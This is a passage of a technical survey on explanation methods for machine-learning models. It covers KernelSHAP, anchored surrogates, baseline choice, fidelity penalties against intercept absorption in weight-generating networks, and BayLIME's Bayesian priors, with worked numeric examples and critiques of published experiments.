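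Unlike LIME's weights, these weights are equally high near the baseline and near the explained input. With ten features, a subset with only one feature on or only one off has 70 times the weight of a subset with five on. Only 20 of the 1,022 subsets between the empty and full ones have one feature on or one off, but they have 39% of the total finite weight.

In the running example, turning on x₁ alone raises the output from 0.60 to 0.80, and turning on x₂ alone raises it to 0.68. Both subsets have a weight of 0.5, so KernelSHAP minimises

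0.5(φ₁ − 0.20)² + 0.5(φ₂ − 0.08)², subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.28.

The solution gives contributions of exactly 0.20 and 0.08. Dividing these by the features' distances from the baseline, 0.5 and 0.8, recovers the slopes of 0.4 and 0.1.

If the baseline and the input have equal outputs, the constraints alone would allow zero contributions, but the sampled subsets can still reveal the effects. For example, the output at the baseline (0.4, 1.2) is also 0.88, yet KernelSHAP gives x₁ a contribution of 0.04 and x₂ one of −0.04.

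### The total and its division

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) separates KernelSHAP's solution into two parts. One gives every feature an equal share of f(x) − v(∅), and the other contains each feature's difference from that share. In the running example, the equal share is 0.14. The regression on the sampled subsets then adds 0.06 for x₁ and subtracts 0.06 for x₂.

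Because the contributions must add up to a fixed total, a growing ridge penalty moves them towards the equal share of 0.14 instead of zero, so a strong penalty makes the features look equally important. An L1 penalty cannot change the division while the contributions all have the same sign, because their absolute values then always have the same sum.

Sampling error also affects only how the total is divided among the features. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, point out that satisfying both constraints takes only two runs of the classifier, whereas an exact fit needs all 2ᵈ subsets. They repeated KernelSHAP 250 times for one prediction on census data and found that nearly all its error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. Pairing each sampled subset with its complement (all the other features) reduced the variation. A correct sum is therefore no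 evidence that the individual contributions are accurate. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the check on the sum trivial for methods that satisfy it by construction.

The same constraints can prevent absorption in weight-generating networks. *FastSHAP* (2021) describes a network trained with KernelSHAP's objective to produce contributions for any input. The constant is the classifier's output with all features off, so the network has no intercept to adjust. Each training input also has many altered copies with known outputs, whereas the Interpretable Mesomorphic Network had only one output per input, which left its formula undetermined.

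Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained such networks for eight definitions of a missing feature and compared the results with KernelSHAP runs that used many samples. The network and KernelSHAP agreed on the most important feature 90% of the time with a baseline of zero and 83% with the average as the baseline. They agreed only 53% of the time with a definition based on counterfactuals, which are inputs altered to produce a different output. A network can therefore satisfy the constraint on the total and still rank the features differently from the method it imitates.

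### Anchored explanations with a free intercept

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use the anchoring constraint, which requires an exact match at the explained input, and allow at most k nonzero weights. Features are +1 or −1, except for one that is always +1. Its weight is a free intercept and counts towards k.

The absorbed surrogate therefore satisfies both constraints with a single weight, and the faster of the two algorithms starts from it. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on sampled neighbours, then moves the result to the nearest surrogate that satisfies the constraints. Since anchoring is satisfied from the start, only fitting the neighbours' outputs shifts weight from the intercept to the features.

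Their guarantees concern two errors. The fidelity error is the average of ¼(g(z) − f(z))² over neighbours z. The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those neighbours for which the surrogate gives the same output as at x. It is low if the classifier's output also stays nearly the same for them. Koriche and colleagues proved that for an anchored surrogate

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ · fidelity error.

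Here a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood, the reverse of LIME's bandwidth. With k = 5 and σ = 1, each feature has a 27% chance of flipping, and the factor is 4.8.

An absorbed surrogate gives every neighbour the same output, so its two errors are equal. Both are small only if the classifier's output changes little over the neighbourhood. The bound therefore cannot certify an absorbed surrogate when the classifier responds strongly to the features, but this protection comes from measuring the error on neighbours.

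Another theorem gives the number of samples needed to estimate the fidelity error reliably. With five weights, 100 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 2.9 million samples. Koriche and colleagues consider this figure very conservative, and in their experiments the relevance error stopped falling at 1,000 to 5,000 samples.

The experiments covered 160 predictions of neural networks trained on 16 datasets. LIME never matched the network's output exactly, and its average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across datasets, on an output scale from −1 to 1. MAPLE, which chooses neighbours with a random forest, satisfied anchoring consistently only on a dataset of medical charges. Its surrogates there were constants, with a fidelity error of 0.013, compared with 0.001 for the other methods. An explanation can therefore satisfy anchoring in practice while showing no feature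 effects.

Koriche and colleagues also varied the number of samples on four of the datasets. With only 100 samples, both of their algorithms had a lower relevance error than LIME with 100,000. They attribute this to LIME's failure to match the output at the explained input, which more data cannot correct.

The missed match cannot be the direct cause, though, because the relevance error does not depend on the intercept. A neighbour counts if the surrogate gives it the same output as x, and the intercept cancels from that comparison. Adding the gap to LIME's intercept would make the match exact and leave the relevance error unchanged. The difference must come from which features each method selects and how it weights them. Anchoring can affect these only through the fit.

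Dividing every feature coefficient by ten and adjusting the intercept would not change the relevance error either. The comparison is good evidence that the anchored methods select informative features from few samples, but it does not test whether the coefficients are the right size. The fidelity error does depend on their size. With 5,000 samples, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact algorithm on 14 of the 16 datasets. LIME has more freedom to reduce that error because it does not have to match the output at x.

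### Dependence on the baseline

With the constant fixed, the explanation accounts for why the output at x differs from the output at a particular baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives a contribution of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₂ receives the whole contribution of 1 because x₁ already has its final value.

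*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same dependence for forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection whose states trace out two lobes. It uses Integrated Gradients, whose contributions also add up to the difference from a baseline. The explanations treat the lobes roughly alike when the baseline is the average state, but when the baseline is in the left lobe, the contributions are close to zero for nearby states and grow towards the right lobe.

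Common tests may not help in choosing between baselines. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that model physical systems, reports that zero and average baselines gave very different maps for the same fluid-flow sample but similar faithfulness scores. It recommends publishing the baseline with the explanation. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, the zero baseline had the best average score on a deletion test, but the people reviewing cases found its explanations the least clear of all eight types, with odds of a "clear" rating 43% below average. None of the eight reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate.

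Even a stated baseline can give the wrong answer about local effects, so Sarpong and Commey are too lenient when they fault baseline dependence only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. In their own saturation example, the function 1 − e^(−5x) has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1, but its output there is 0.993 higher than at zero. Fixing the constant at the output for x = 0 forces the surrogate's coefficient to be 0.993, about 30 times the local slope. This coefficient correctly describes the total rise from the baseline but greatly exaggerates the effect of a small change at x = 1. The correct local fit has an intercept of about 0.96, and fixing the constant moves that amount into the feature's coefficient.

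Absorption can also return if the constant and the features use different baselines. In the running example, the output at the average input is 0.85. Fixing b₀ at this value while still multiplying the coefficients by the raw feature values leaves only 0.03 for the features. The smallest solution then has coefficients of 0.017 and 0.027. The correct constraint for this baseline is b₀ + 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₂ = 0.85.

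A baseline close to the explained input avoids the distant changes that distort local effects. If it differs from the input in only one feature, it also determines how much credit that feature gets. With one such comparison per feature, the changes in the classifier's output determine every coefficient, so the intercept can stay free, as in the unpenalised LIME fit on a very narrow neighbourhood.

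## Penalties that tie coefficients to the classifier's local changes

Comparing a classifier's output at an input with its output at nearby points shows the feature effects without restricting the intercept. A weight-generating network can learn from these comparisons if its training objective penalises coefficients that do not match how the output changes around each input.

### The gradient penalty

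The most direct version is the squared distance between the generated coefficients and the network's partial derivatives:

Σⱼ (wⱼ(x) − ∂g/∂xⱼ)²,

where g is the network's own prediction. The penalty is the squared size of the extra terms in the product rule, which carry the missing effects in an absorbed surrogate. If the network reproduces the running example exactly, the penalty equals the infidelity divided by the variance of the changes, so it is again 0.17 for the absorbed surrogate and 0 for the faithful one.

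Any smooth function can have zero penalty, because the faithful solution always achieves it. A useless network whose output never changes can also have zero penalty, so the objective must still include the prediction error.

Hammer and colleagues describe this penalty as ideal in theory but give two reasons against using it. The first is that training takes much more memory and time, especially with many features. Computing the slopes requires a backward pass through the network, and training then has to differentiate the result again with respect to the network's parameters, a process called "double backpropagation".

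The second reason is noise. Suppose a network computes the running example plus a small ripple, 0.001·sin(1000x₁). The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it makes the slope in x₁ vary between −0.6 and 1.4. Over a step of 0.1, the average slope stays within 0.02 of the original 0.4.

Such fluctuations are part of the network's function, not errors in computing the gradient. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trace the grainy gradients of image classifiers to the sharp transitions that ReLU units create. Otherwise identical networks trained with a smoothed ReLU had smoother gradients. Smoothing only the explanation makes it less faithful, because it then describes a smoother function than the network's. The exact gradient is correct, but it may be valid only over distances too small to interest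 a user.

### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a gradient penalty in 2018, in what they called self-explaining neural networks. Their model multiplies each coefficient θⱼ(x) by a concept hⱼ(x), which may be an original feature or something the network learns, such as a type of pen stroke. The penalty is

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where J(x) contains the slopes of the concepts with respect to the features. If the features themselves are the concepts, this is the unsquared distance between the coefficients and the gradient.

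The formula θ(x)ᵀx has no intercept, so in the running example it cannot both match the output and have a zero penalty. The true slopes alone give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28 instead of 0.88. If a designer adds an intercept that varies with the input, the penalty has to use the gradient of the whole output, including the intercept. Otherwise it compares θ(x) only with the slopes of θ(x)ᵀx, and coefficients of zero satisfy it perfectly.

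The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between accuracy and the stability of explanations on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal reoffending risk scores, and on a breast cancer dataset, although the penalty often improved accuracy.

These experiments are weak evidence about the size of the coefficients, because explanations that are always zero are perfectly stable. To test learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, so the drop in the model's score equals the concept's contribution by construction. This test does not measure effects that pass through changes in the other coefficients.

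### ExpO and the model's own linearity

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) describes ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), which trains an ordinary network so that a separate method such as LIME can explain it more accurately. For each training input, ExpO samples points nearby, runs the network on them, fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares, and adds the average squared error of that fit to the training objective.

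With d features and m sampled points, the fit takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations, and m must be at least d. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets. It reduced the error of LIME's surrogates on nearby points by at least 25%, and often by more than half, while the network's own prediction error stayed similar or fell. Standard L1 and L2 penalties on the network's parameters did not significantly affect explanation quality.

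The ExpO paper also reports a user study in which people changed one feature at a time to move a predicted house price into a target range. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. This is useful evidence because the study tests whether people can act on the explanations, rather than measuring the quantity that ExpO optimises.

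ExpO would not prevent intercept absorption in a weight-generating network, because it fits new coefficients to the network's outputs and does not use the ones the network generates. In the running example, the outputs are exactly linear, so ExpO's penalty is zero even if every generated coefficient is zero.

### Local Fidelity Regularization

To correct the collapse they observed, Hammer and colleagues use Local Fidelity Regularization, which also compares outputs at nearby points but tests the generated coefficients themselves. For each training input x, it computes the same unscaled infidelity they use for validation, in five steps.

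1. Pick a random neighbour x′ from the training data with the same class, or with a similar target value in regression.
2. Place an artificial point on the line between them, x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), with α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Repeat both steps until there are K such points.
3. Run the complete network at each artificial point to get g(x̃), including a new intercept and new coefficients.
4. Extrapolate to the same point with the formula generated for x, which gives w₀(x) + Σ wⱼ(x)x̃ⱼ.
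5. Average the squared difference between these two values over the K points.

Training adds this average, multiplied by a weight γ, to the prediction error and the original L1 penalty. The method needs no derivatives with respect to the features, and the distance between real neighbours sets the scale of the comparison.

An absorbed surrogate has zero coefficients, so its extrapolation from x predicts g(x) everywhere. Its penalty is the average of (g(x̃) − g(x))² over the neighbours x̃. In the running example, the outputs at the neighbours (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.9) are 0.92 and 0.89. The absorbed surrogate predicts 0.88 at both, so its penalty is (0.04² + 0.01²)/2 = 0.00085.

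A penalty of zero, together with a match at x, requires

b₀ + 0.5b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 0.88,

b₀ + 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 0.92,

b₀ + 0.5b₁ + 0.9b₂ = 0.89.

Subtracting the first equation from the others gives b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.1, so the intercept is 0.6. Output matching alone can't determine these values because it doesn't include the equations from the two neighbours.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Hammer and colleagues keep the L1 penalty, which favours the intercept over the coefficients, so γ has to be large enough to outweigh it. The next table shows the best surrogate for the running example when it uses these two neighbours, must match the classifier exactly at x and has an L1 strength of 0.01.

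| γ | Intercept | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.641 | 0.350 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.604 | 0.395 | 0.098 |

With γ = 1, absorption is still complete. The γ needed also depends on how far away the neighbours are, because moving them ten times closer makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. If the neighbours were only 0.01 away, even γ = 100 would leave both coefficients at zero.

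Hammer and colleagues first choose the L1 strength for predictive performance alone, then choose γ with the score described earlier, which weights predictive performance and the improvement in infidelity equally. The selected models typically had an improvement ratio of 0.98 to 0.99, where 0.5 means no improvement.

### What the neighbours leave undetermined

The neighbours must differ from the input in enough directions. If x₁ and x₂ always rise together in the data, a neighbour at (0.6, 0.9) shows only that the coefficients add up to 0.5. Placing more artificial points on the same line adds no information.

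In a dataset with more features than rows, the outputs never determine all the coefficients. Hammer and colleagues list 414 rows for the Christine dataset. Even if every other row served as a neighbour, the outputs would give at most 414 equations for the 1,637 unknowns in each formula. The combinations of features whose weights are left undetermined do not vary in the data, so those weights hardly affect predictions for similar rows, but they can change which features get the credit.

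The penalty also fails to constrain some coefficients when neighbours are taken only from the same class. If a feature differs between classes but not within them, no artificial point changes it, so its coefficient is left free, even though that feature may be the one that best separates the classes.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that the size of the perturbations can make explanations inconsistent. In Local Fidelity Regularization, that size depends on the distance to the neighbours, which is larger where data are sparse. Coefficients in a sparse region therefore describe a broader trend than those in a dense one, but the formula does not show this difference.

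### Recovered effects in the two-feature test

Hammer and colleagues repeated the test on 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with the new penalty. At the same input as before, both networks produced almost exactly the right intercept.

| | True values | Plain network, γ = 100 | TabResNet, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.9683 | 0.9676 | 0.9674 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.6670 | 0.6562 | 0.5673 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.9049 | 0.9130 | 0.9039 |
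| Test error | 0.0100 | 0.0118 | 0.0244 |

The plain network's coefficients moved from close to zero to within 2% of the true effects, while test error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118. With TabResNet, test error fell from 0.0444 to 0.0244, but the estimated effect of x₁ was still 15% too small. The plain network's γ was the largest of the five values tried, so a larger value might have scored better.

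This is the clearest evidence that the penalty reverses intercept absorption, because it includes the individual weights, but it covers only the same single input and random seed.

### Results on the benchmark tasks

The XAI-Bench tasks give broader evidence, with ten random seeds each. Hammer and colleagues' main measure is scaled infidelity, which is roughly the mean squared error of the coefficients. With a TabResNet backbone, the results were:

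| Explanation | Linear task | Non-linear task | Piecewise task |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the new penalty | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Without it | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.95 |
| LIME | 0.00 | 0.43 | 3.20 |
| SHAP | 0.09 | 1.61 | 4.38 |
| Random | 5.98 | 6.00 | 8.81 |

The methods differed little on measures based on rankings or correlations, and their confidence intervals largely overlapped. The main exception was the correlation with Shapley values on the piecewise task, which the penalty raised from 0.34 to 0.81, close to LIME's 0.82. On the non-linear task, this correlation was about zero with and without the penalty, even though scaled infidelity fell by more than two thirds.

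The piecewise result of 0.13 did not carry over to the other backbones. The next table shows their scores with the penalty and how far the piecewise score fell.

| Backbone | Linear | Non-linear | Piecewise | Fall in piecewise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.07 | 0.37 | 3.45 | 23% |
| TabResNet | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 97% |
| FT-Transformer | 0.00 | 0.28 | 3.61 | 81% |
| NODE | 0.02 | 0.55 | 2.34 | 25% |

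The penalty lowered the score or left it unchanged in every case. But on the piecewise task, the other three backbones still had scores at least 18 times TabResNet's, so their coefficients still described the networks' local behaviour poorly.

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

Hammer and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to a separate TabResNet trained without the penalty, so LIME's score of 3.20 includes the difficulty of describing that model's steps with a linear formula. The gap between 3.20 and 0.13 therefore does not show that the penalty yields explanations 25 times as accurate as LIME's for the same model.

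The new penalty makes this task easier by changing the predictor. A network can reduce the penalty by correcting its coefficients or by making its output more linear between neighbours. In the two-feature test, even the true slopes leave a gap equal to the product of the steps in x₁ and x₂. A penalty of zero for every input would require the output to be linear across each group of overlapping neighbourhoods, whereas the gradient penalty puts no such limit on smooth functions.

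ExpO shows how much such training can change a model. In one of Plumb and colleagues' examples from a housing dataset, LIME's error on nearby points fell from 1.15 to 0.02, while one coefficient in the explanation went from −0.4 to −0.2 and another from −0.3 to −0.5. The second explanation is more accurate, but it describes a model that uses the features differently.

The low piecewise score might therefore mean that TabResNet no longer reproduced the steps faithfully. The benchmark tables do not include prediction errors, and the rule for choosing γ would allow a large loss of accuracy. If infidelity fell in the same proportion on the validation data as on the test data, the improvement ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.97. With equal weights, this rise would outweigh a fall in R² of up to 0.47.

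SHAP is also a poor comparison because it does not estimate slopes. Dividing a Shapley value by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope if the model is linear, but if the model is curved, it gives an average over changes that may be far from the input. Plumb and colleagues also note that attributions of this kind measure something different from local approximations. SHAP's high scaled infidelity therefore does not show that it computed Shapley values badly.

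Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model, tabular LIME's coefficients are proportional but not equal to the partial derivatives. LIME's score of 0.00 on the linear task suggests that Hammer and colleagues ran it without binning or rescaled its output. Even so, its neighbourhoods may have been wider than the changes used in the test.

The penalty trains the network on almost the same quantity that scaled infidelity measures. Good scores on new inputs show that this training generalises, but LIME and SHAP did not optimise that quantity. A fairer comparison would run LIME on the network trained with the penalty, using the same neighbourhoods, and also report prediction error.

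### Accuracy on real data

Hammer and colleagues compared predictive performance on seven real datasets using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| KC1 | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Blood Transfusion | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
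| Australian | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Christine | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| Fabert | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The penalty improved AUROC on five datasets and reduced it on two. The average gain of 0.010 is about as large as its standard error, so these datasets do not establish that the penalty improves accuracy, though they do suggest that it does little harm on average. On Christine and Fabert, which have by far the most features, validation selected γ = 20, although a smaller value such as 0.5 did noticeably better on the test data.

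Logistic regression, which uses one set of coefficients for every input, had a slightly higher average than the penalised network. Across these datasets as a group, a user could therefore get the same accuracy from a model that has no absorption problem. The network's largest lead was 0.030, on Jasmine. The tree-based method CatBoost averaged 0.829.

### Training only the explainer

If the classifier f is already fixed, the penalty should use its outputs instead of the surrogate's own. For each input x, the explainer then minimises

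(f(x) − g(x))² + γ · (1/K) Σₖ (f(x̃ₖ) − w₀(x) − Σⱼ wⱼ(x)x̃ₖⱼ)².

Because the classifier is fixed, training can no longer reduce the penalty by making the classifier more linear. If the classifier curves or jumps between neighbours, even the best coefficients leave some error. The result is close to fitting a LIME surrogate for every training input at once, with one network generating all the surrogates. The classifier's outputs at the artificial points can be computed once and reused throughout training.

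The gradient penalty also requires less computation. If the classifier is differentiable and its internals are available, the explainer can learn its slopes as fixed targets by ordinary regression, without double backpropagation. For a decision tree, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere, differences in output between neighbours are the better target.

The training targets do not need to be exact. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes stochastic amortization, which trains a network by squared error on noisy, precomputed explanations. If the noise averages to zero, the best prediction under squared error is the underlying explanation. Training would not remove a consistent bias, so a network trained on flattened LIME coefficients would learn to produce flattened ones.

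The penalty has to compare the classifier's slopes with the coefficients w(x). *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) trains a network to match both the values and the derivatives of a known function, and saves computation by comparing derivatives along random directions. This would not prevent absorption if applied only to the final output of a weight-generating network. A network with intercept absorption that reproduces f everywhere already has the right derivatives, because its intercept changes correctly from input to input.

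*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) notes that theory has not yet established which prediction problems, if any, benefit from training on derivatives.

Eisenberg and colleagues timed several other learned explainers for a fixed predictor. Building one took between 41 and 105 seconds per dataset. Each prediction and its explanation then took about 27 milliseconds together, whereas LIME needed about 14.6 seconds per input. Even the slowest explainer to build would therefore take less total time than LIME after eight inputs. For a handful of explanations, fitting each input separately may be simpler and avoids the risk that a shared network generalises badly.

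### Feature dropout in the NAMformer

Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, addressed a related problem without comparing slopes. Their NAMformer predicts with

β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G(x₁, …, xₚ),

where each fⱼ depends on one feature and G is a transformer that combines all of them. Since G could produce the whole prediction by itself, the single-feature terms could end up empty. The varying intercept w₀(x) has the same power in a weight-generating network.

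The NAMformer counters this with feature dropout, which randomly leaves out terms during training. Whenever G is missing, the single-feature terms have to predict the target without it. With three features and a dropout probability of 0.1, G is the only term missing in 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7.3%, of cases.

Thielmann and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns a much rarer event, in which only fₖ remains. They bound its error by 2R, where R is the average training loss across all dropout patterns. To get this bound, they assume that the loss is spread evenly over the patterns, which largely presupposes that one feature alone predicts nearly as well as the other combinations. Without this assumption, the same argument gives only a bound of R/p, where p is the probability that only fₖ remains. For three features, p is 0.9 × 0.1³, so the bound is about 1,100R.

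The experiments are more encouraging. Thielmann and colleagues generated data from a sum of single-feature effects plus the product of all the features, then compared the recovered effects with the true ones. R² suits this comparison because it falls when a recovered effect has the right shape but the wrong size.

| Model | 3 features | 5 features | 7 features | 9 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
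| NAMformer, one-hot encoding | 0.826 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.826 |
| Neural additive model | 0.741 | 0.611 | 0.629 | 0.507 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.800 | 0.466 | 0.356 | 0.299 |

The neural additive model used the same dropout but had no joint term, so its single-feature terms also had to account for the interaction. All the NAMformer versions used a dropout probability of 0.1, so the comparison does not show how much of the recovery came from dropout. On eight real datasets, the NAMformer's accuracy was similar to that of an FT-Transformer with the same settings.

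The NAMformer's effects are averages over the other features, not local slopes. For the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent features that average zero, the average effect of x₁ has a slope of 1 everywhere. The local slope for x₁ is 1 + x₂, which was 0.667 at Hammer and colleagues' test input.

Dropout would also help a weight-generating network less than it helps the NAMformer. In the NAMformer, fⱼ takes only xⱼ as input, so it cannot represent another feature's effect unless the two features are related. Each generated coefficient wⱼ(x), however, depends on all the features. Randomly dropping the intercept would force the coefficients to produce the output, but any of them could do so, and the effects could still be attributed to the wrong features.

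## Priors on the coefficients

An ordinary penalty favours coefficients near zero, so when the data carry little information, the surrogate shows almost no feature effects. The penalty is a prior, an expectation about the coefficients that the fit balances against the data, and it is centred on zero. An analyst who has reason to expect a particular effect can centre the prior on that effect instead. When the data are weak, the surrogate then shows the expected effect even if the classifier does not have it.

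### Moving the centre of a ridge penalty

Take the one-feature surrogate from the section on shrinkage and replace its penalty λb² with λ(b − m)², where m is the prior mean, the coefficient the analyst expects. The intercept is still unpenalised, so its best value is again ȳ − b·z̄. Up to a constant, the fit then minimises

Szz·b² − 2Szy·b + λ(b − m)²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

b = (Szy + λm) / (Szz + λ).

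The penalised slope is a weighted average of the unpenalised slope, Szy/Szz, and the prior mean m, with weights Szz and λ. It is also the most probable value of b if b has a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and the outputs scatter around the line with variance σ². In that case λ = σ²/τ², so a narrower prior gives a larger λ. Most classifiers always give the same output for the same input, so the scatter here is mainly variation in the output that a straight line cannot fit.

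The table uses the earlier classifier, whose output is 0.5 + 0.4z, with λ = 1 and 1,000 samples, half of which have z = 1. Szz is 0.25 if every sample has weight 0.001 and 250 if every sample has weight 1.

| Prior mean m | Coefficient, Szz = 0.25 | Intercept, Szz = 0.25 | Coefficient, Szz = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.398 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.400 |
| −0.3 | −0.16 | 0.78 | 0.397 |

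The choice of prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data. When the data are weak, the prior centred on 0.3 recovers most of the effect and brings the intercept close to its true value of 0.5, while the prior centred on −0.3 reverses the effect's sign.

If the prior is centred on m and the true effect is a, the coefficient's error is (m − a)·λ/(Szz + λ). This prior does better than one centred on zero only if m lies between 0 and 2a. If the classifier is flat, so that a = 0, every nonzero prior mean makes the explanation worse. With m = 0.3 and Szz = 0.25, a feature with no effect gets a coefficient of 0.24. A zero-centred prior avoids this error but shrinks real effects towards zero when data are weak.

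Comparing the surrogate's output with the model's at the explained input may not reveal a bad prior. If nearly all the weight is on that input, Szz is close to zero, so b is close to m and the intercept is about 0.9 − m. The surrogate then predicts the correct 0.9 for any m.

A better check is to fit the same samples twice with different prior means m. The change in the coefficient divided by the change in m equals λ/(Szz + λ), the prior's weight in the estimate. In the weak-data case, moving m from −0.3 to 0.3 moves the coefficient by 0.48, so the prior's weight is 80%, compared with 0.4% in the other case.

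### Effects that only the prior determines

Some coefficients depend on the prior no matter how many samples there are. If x₁ and x₂ always rise and fall together in the running example, the samples determine only the sum of their coefficients, which is 0.5. A weak zero-centred ridge penalty splits this equally, giving 0.25 each. With prior means of 0.3 and 0.05, which add up to 0.35, the fit adds half the missing 0.15 to each and gets 0.375 and 0.125. These are close to the true values of 0.4 and 0.1 only because the prior was good.

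A weight-generating network trained by output matching is the extreme case, because it has only one equation per input. Suppose its penalty pulls the coefficients towards 0.3 and 0.2 and leaves the intercept free. At (0.5, 0.8) the network can output exactly those coefficients with an intercept of 0.57, which gives the correct 0.88. Adjusting the intercept this way at every input gives zero error and zero penalty. Every explanation then has the prior's coefficients, and the intercept absorbs every difference between the prior and the classifier instead of the whole prediction.

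### BayLIME's regression

LIME's explanations vary from run to run because each run draws new samples. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) show this in *BayLIME* with a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. With a 20-second limit, LIME has time for only about 100 altered copies of the photograph, and three runs highlight noticeably different parts of it. To stabilise the explanations, BayLIME replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one that accepts a prior mean for every coefficient.

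The method assumes that each output equals a linear function of the features plus normal noise with precision α, where precision is one divided by the variance. The coefficients have a normal prior with mean vector μ₀ and precision λ₀. With the altered copies as the rows of X, their closeness weights on the diagonal of W and the outputs in y, the estimated coefficients are

(λ₀I + αXᵀWX)⁻¹ (λ₀μ₀ + αXᵀWy).

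The ratio λ₀/α corresponds to the penalty λ in the one-feature formula. For a single standardised feature and n samples of equal weight w, the estimate simplifies to

[λ₀ / (λ₀ + αwn)] · μ₀ + [αwn / (λ₀ + αwn)] · (unpenalised estimate).

Zhao and colleagues interpret λ₀ as the number of earlier data points behind the prior, and αwn as the effective number of new ones. With λ₀/α = 20 and samples of weight 1, the prior's share of the total is 17% for 100 samples and 2% for 1,000. With λ₀/α = 200, the shares are 67% and 17%. Narrowing the neighbourhood also gives the prior more influence, because it lowers w.

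BayLIME has three settings. The first uses a prior mean of zero and estimates both precisions from the samples. The second takes μ₀ and λ₀ from the user and estimates only α, and the third takes all three from the user. Only the second and third can pull a coefficient towards a nonzero value.

### Where BayLIME's priors come from

One source of priors is earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. Zhao and colleagues average them to get μ₀ and base λ₀ on how many there are. Averaging reduces random variation between runs but keeps any consistent flattening in the earlier explanations. In the weak-data example, a first fit with a zero prior gives 0.08, and using that as the prior mean for a second fit to equally weak data gives only 0.144. After ten fits chained this way, the coefficient reaches 0.357. A single zero-centred fit with λ = 0.03 would give the same value, so chaining priors here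 amounts to weakening the penalty.

For images, they also take priors from GradCAM, which uses gradients inside an image network to produce a heatmap of important regions. They rescale the heatmap to the range of the surrogate's coefficients because the two are in different units. The prior can then indicate which regions matter most, but the rescaling sets its overall size.

The third source of priors is software for checking models. Zhao and colleagues use NeuralCleanse, which searches a network for backdoors, hidden trigger patterns that make it give an attacker's chosen answer. NeuralCleanse reconstructs an approximate trigger, and BayLIME uses the location of that reconstruction as the prior for explaining images that contain the real trigger.

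### BayLIME's experiments

To measure consistency, Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times each and computed Kendall's W, which is 1 if all runs rank the features identically and 0 if they do not agree at all. Agreement between LIME runs was very low with fewer than 200 samples. BayLIME with a zero-centred prior was indistinguishable from LIME, whereas informative priors improved agreement, more so at λ₀/α = 200 than at 20. In some settings, agreement first fell and then rose as the number of samples grew. A fixed prior alone is perfectly consistent, as is an estimate from unlimited samples, but an estimate that combines the prior with a moderate number of samples is less consistent.

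A second experiment tested sensitivity to the size of the neighbourhood. For 5,000 random pairs of bandwidths, it measured the distance between the two explanations divided by the difference between the bandwidths. Informative priors clearly reduced the median of this ratio. However, dividing every coefficient by ten would also divide the ratio by ten, so a surrogate whose coefficients were all zero would get the best possible score.

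In deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs per sample size, BayLIME with GradCAM priors outperformed LIME and SHAP, and its lead over LIME shrank as the number of samples grew. GradCAM alone was better only with extremely few samples. These tests depend only on the ranking of image regions, not on the size of the coefficients.

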